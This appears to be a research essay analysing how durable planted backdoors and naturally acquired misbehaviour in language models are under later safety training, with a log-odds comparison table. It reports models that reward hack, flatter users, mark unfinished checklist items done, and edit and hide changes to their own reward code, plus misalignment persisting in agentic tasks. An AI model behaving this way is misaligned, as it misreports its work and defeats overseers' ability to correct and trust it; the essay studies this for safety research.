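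Natural conditional misbehaviour may seem much less durable than a planted backdoor only because it was weaker to begin with. Even a model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers with the cue only 25% of the time, whereas a planted backdoor works almost every time. If chat training reduced this rate from 25% to 0.41%, the log odds fell by 4.4. After the same fall, the planted backdoor in the earlier example, which started with odds of 22,000 to 1, would still work 99.6% of the time.

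### Reward hacking and agentic tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of misalignment that arose from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as cheating a test. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline and became misaligned in other ways too. Anthropic then gave them safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts.

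Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original rate remained on agentic tests, where a model carries out a task through a series of actions. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of the trials in an agentic test might still do so in up to 14% of them.

The agentic tasks acted as a trigger because the safety training never included them. A model that behaved well everywhere and one that behaved well only in chat could have scored the same in that training. A simplicity prior favours the first model, which needs no exception for agentic tasks, so the result counts against using such a prior to predict the effects of safety training. It also counts against the broad reading of the dismantling claim, since much of the machinery for misbehaving in agentic tasks survived training in which it served no purpose.

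Interference fits the results better, because chat and agentic tasks presumably share some but not all weights, and the safety training removed at least 30% of the misalignment even on the most resistant agentic test.

Hubinger's models in the 2024 work already had a conditional rule when their safety training began. The models in this study misbehaved in both chat and agentic tasks, and safety training created the condition by removing only part of the misbehaviour. The result is therefore also evidence about emergence, because it shows that a model can end up with something like a backdoor that nobody planted.

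The study does not show that the models were scheming. They could have learned separate habits for chat and agentic tasks, without planning to behave well until they had a chance to misbehave. The study is therefore a poor test of arguments about the hidden goals of schemers, though it is a good test of whether safety training carries over between contexts.

Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues asked why the method had worked so well there when it had left strong triggers in their own models. One possible reason was that reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself.

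They tested this by instructing GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuning it on wrong answers. When they later asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Using the model's own answers also reduced misalignment in a DeepSeek model, but not in a Qwen model. People often plant backdoors using answers that the model did not write, which may make the conditional behaviour stronger in some models than if it had arisen naturally.

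### Retraining a model that learned to cheat

Another Anthropic project, led by Carson Denison, tested a different kind of later training. As Hubinger described it on AXRP, the researchers put a model through a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. In a later task, the model could earn reward by ticking off items on a checklist without doing them. In the last, it could edit the code that calculated its own reward and hide the change.

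Filan recalls that learning to flatter users made the model mark unfinished items as complete over 40% of the time, which it had not done before. In the last task, the model edited its reward and hid the edit in five of 10,000 trials, although it had never been trained to do so. A model without the earlier training never did this in about 100,000 trials.

The researchers then retrained the model to behave properly in the early tasks. This cut some of the reward hacking in the other tasks by about half, though the effect varied considerably between tasks. Filan suggested that several such measures together might be enough. Hubinger thought this was reasonable, and said these results were better than he had expected, whereas the backdoor results were worse.

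The contrast may be partly due to how the researchers measured success. The table puts the less artificial tests on one log-odds scale. The starting rates in the last three rows are rough or invented. The last column shows the effect that each fall in log odds would have on a planted backdoor with starting odds of 22,000 to 1.

| Later training | Rate before | Rate after | Fall in log odds | Planted backdoor after the same fall |
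|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political model, lowest learning rate | 99.6% | 94.6% | 2.7 | 99.9% |
| Political model, highest learning rate (first run) | 99.6% | 11.1% | 7.6 | 92% |
| Chat after insecure code, with the cue | 25% | 0.41% | 4.4 | 99.6% |
| Retraining on early cheating tasks | 40% | 20% | 1.0 | 99.99% |
| Chat after reward hacking, most resistant agentic test | 20% | 14% | 0.4 | more than 99.99% |

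A training effect that halves a rate of 40% looks like real progress, but the same effect would barely show in a thoroughly planted backdoor. The 2024 backdoors may therefore have seemed durable partly because of how strongly the researchers trained them in.

However, the smallest falls are in the last two rows, where the misbehaviour grew out of rewarded cheating and nobody trained in a secret rule. These results don't support the idea that natural misbehaviour is always easier to remove. The comparison is inconclusive, because the models, methods and amounts of training all differed, and the last row uses the most resistant test. Researchers could compare the two more fairly by planting a backdoor only until it was as strong as some naturally acquired misbehaviour in the same model, then applying the same safety training to both.
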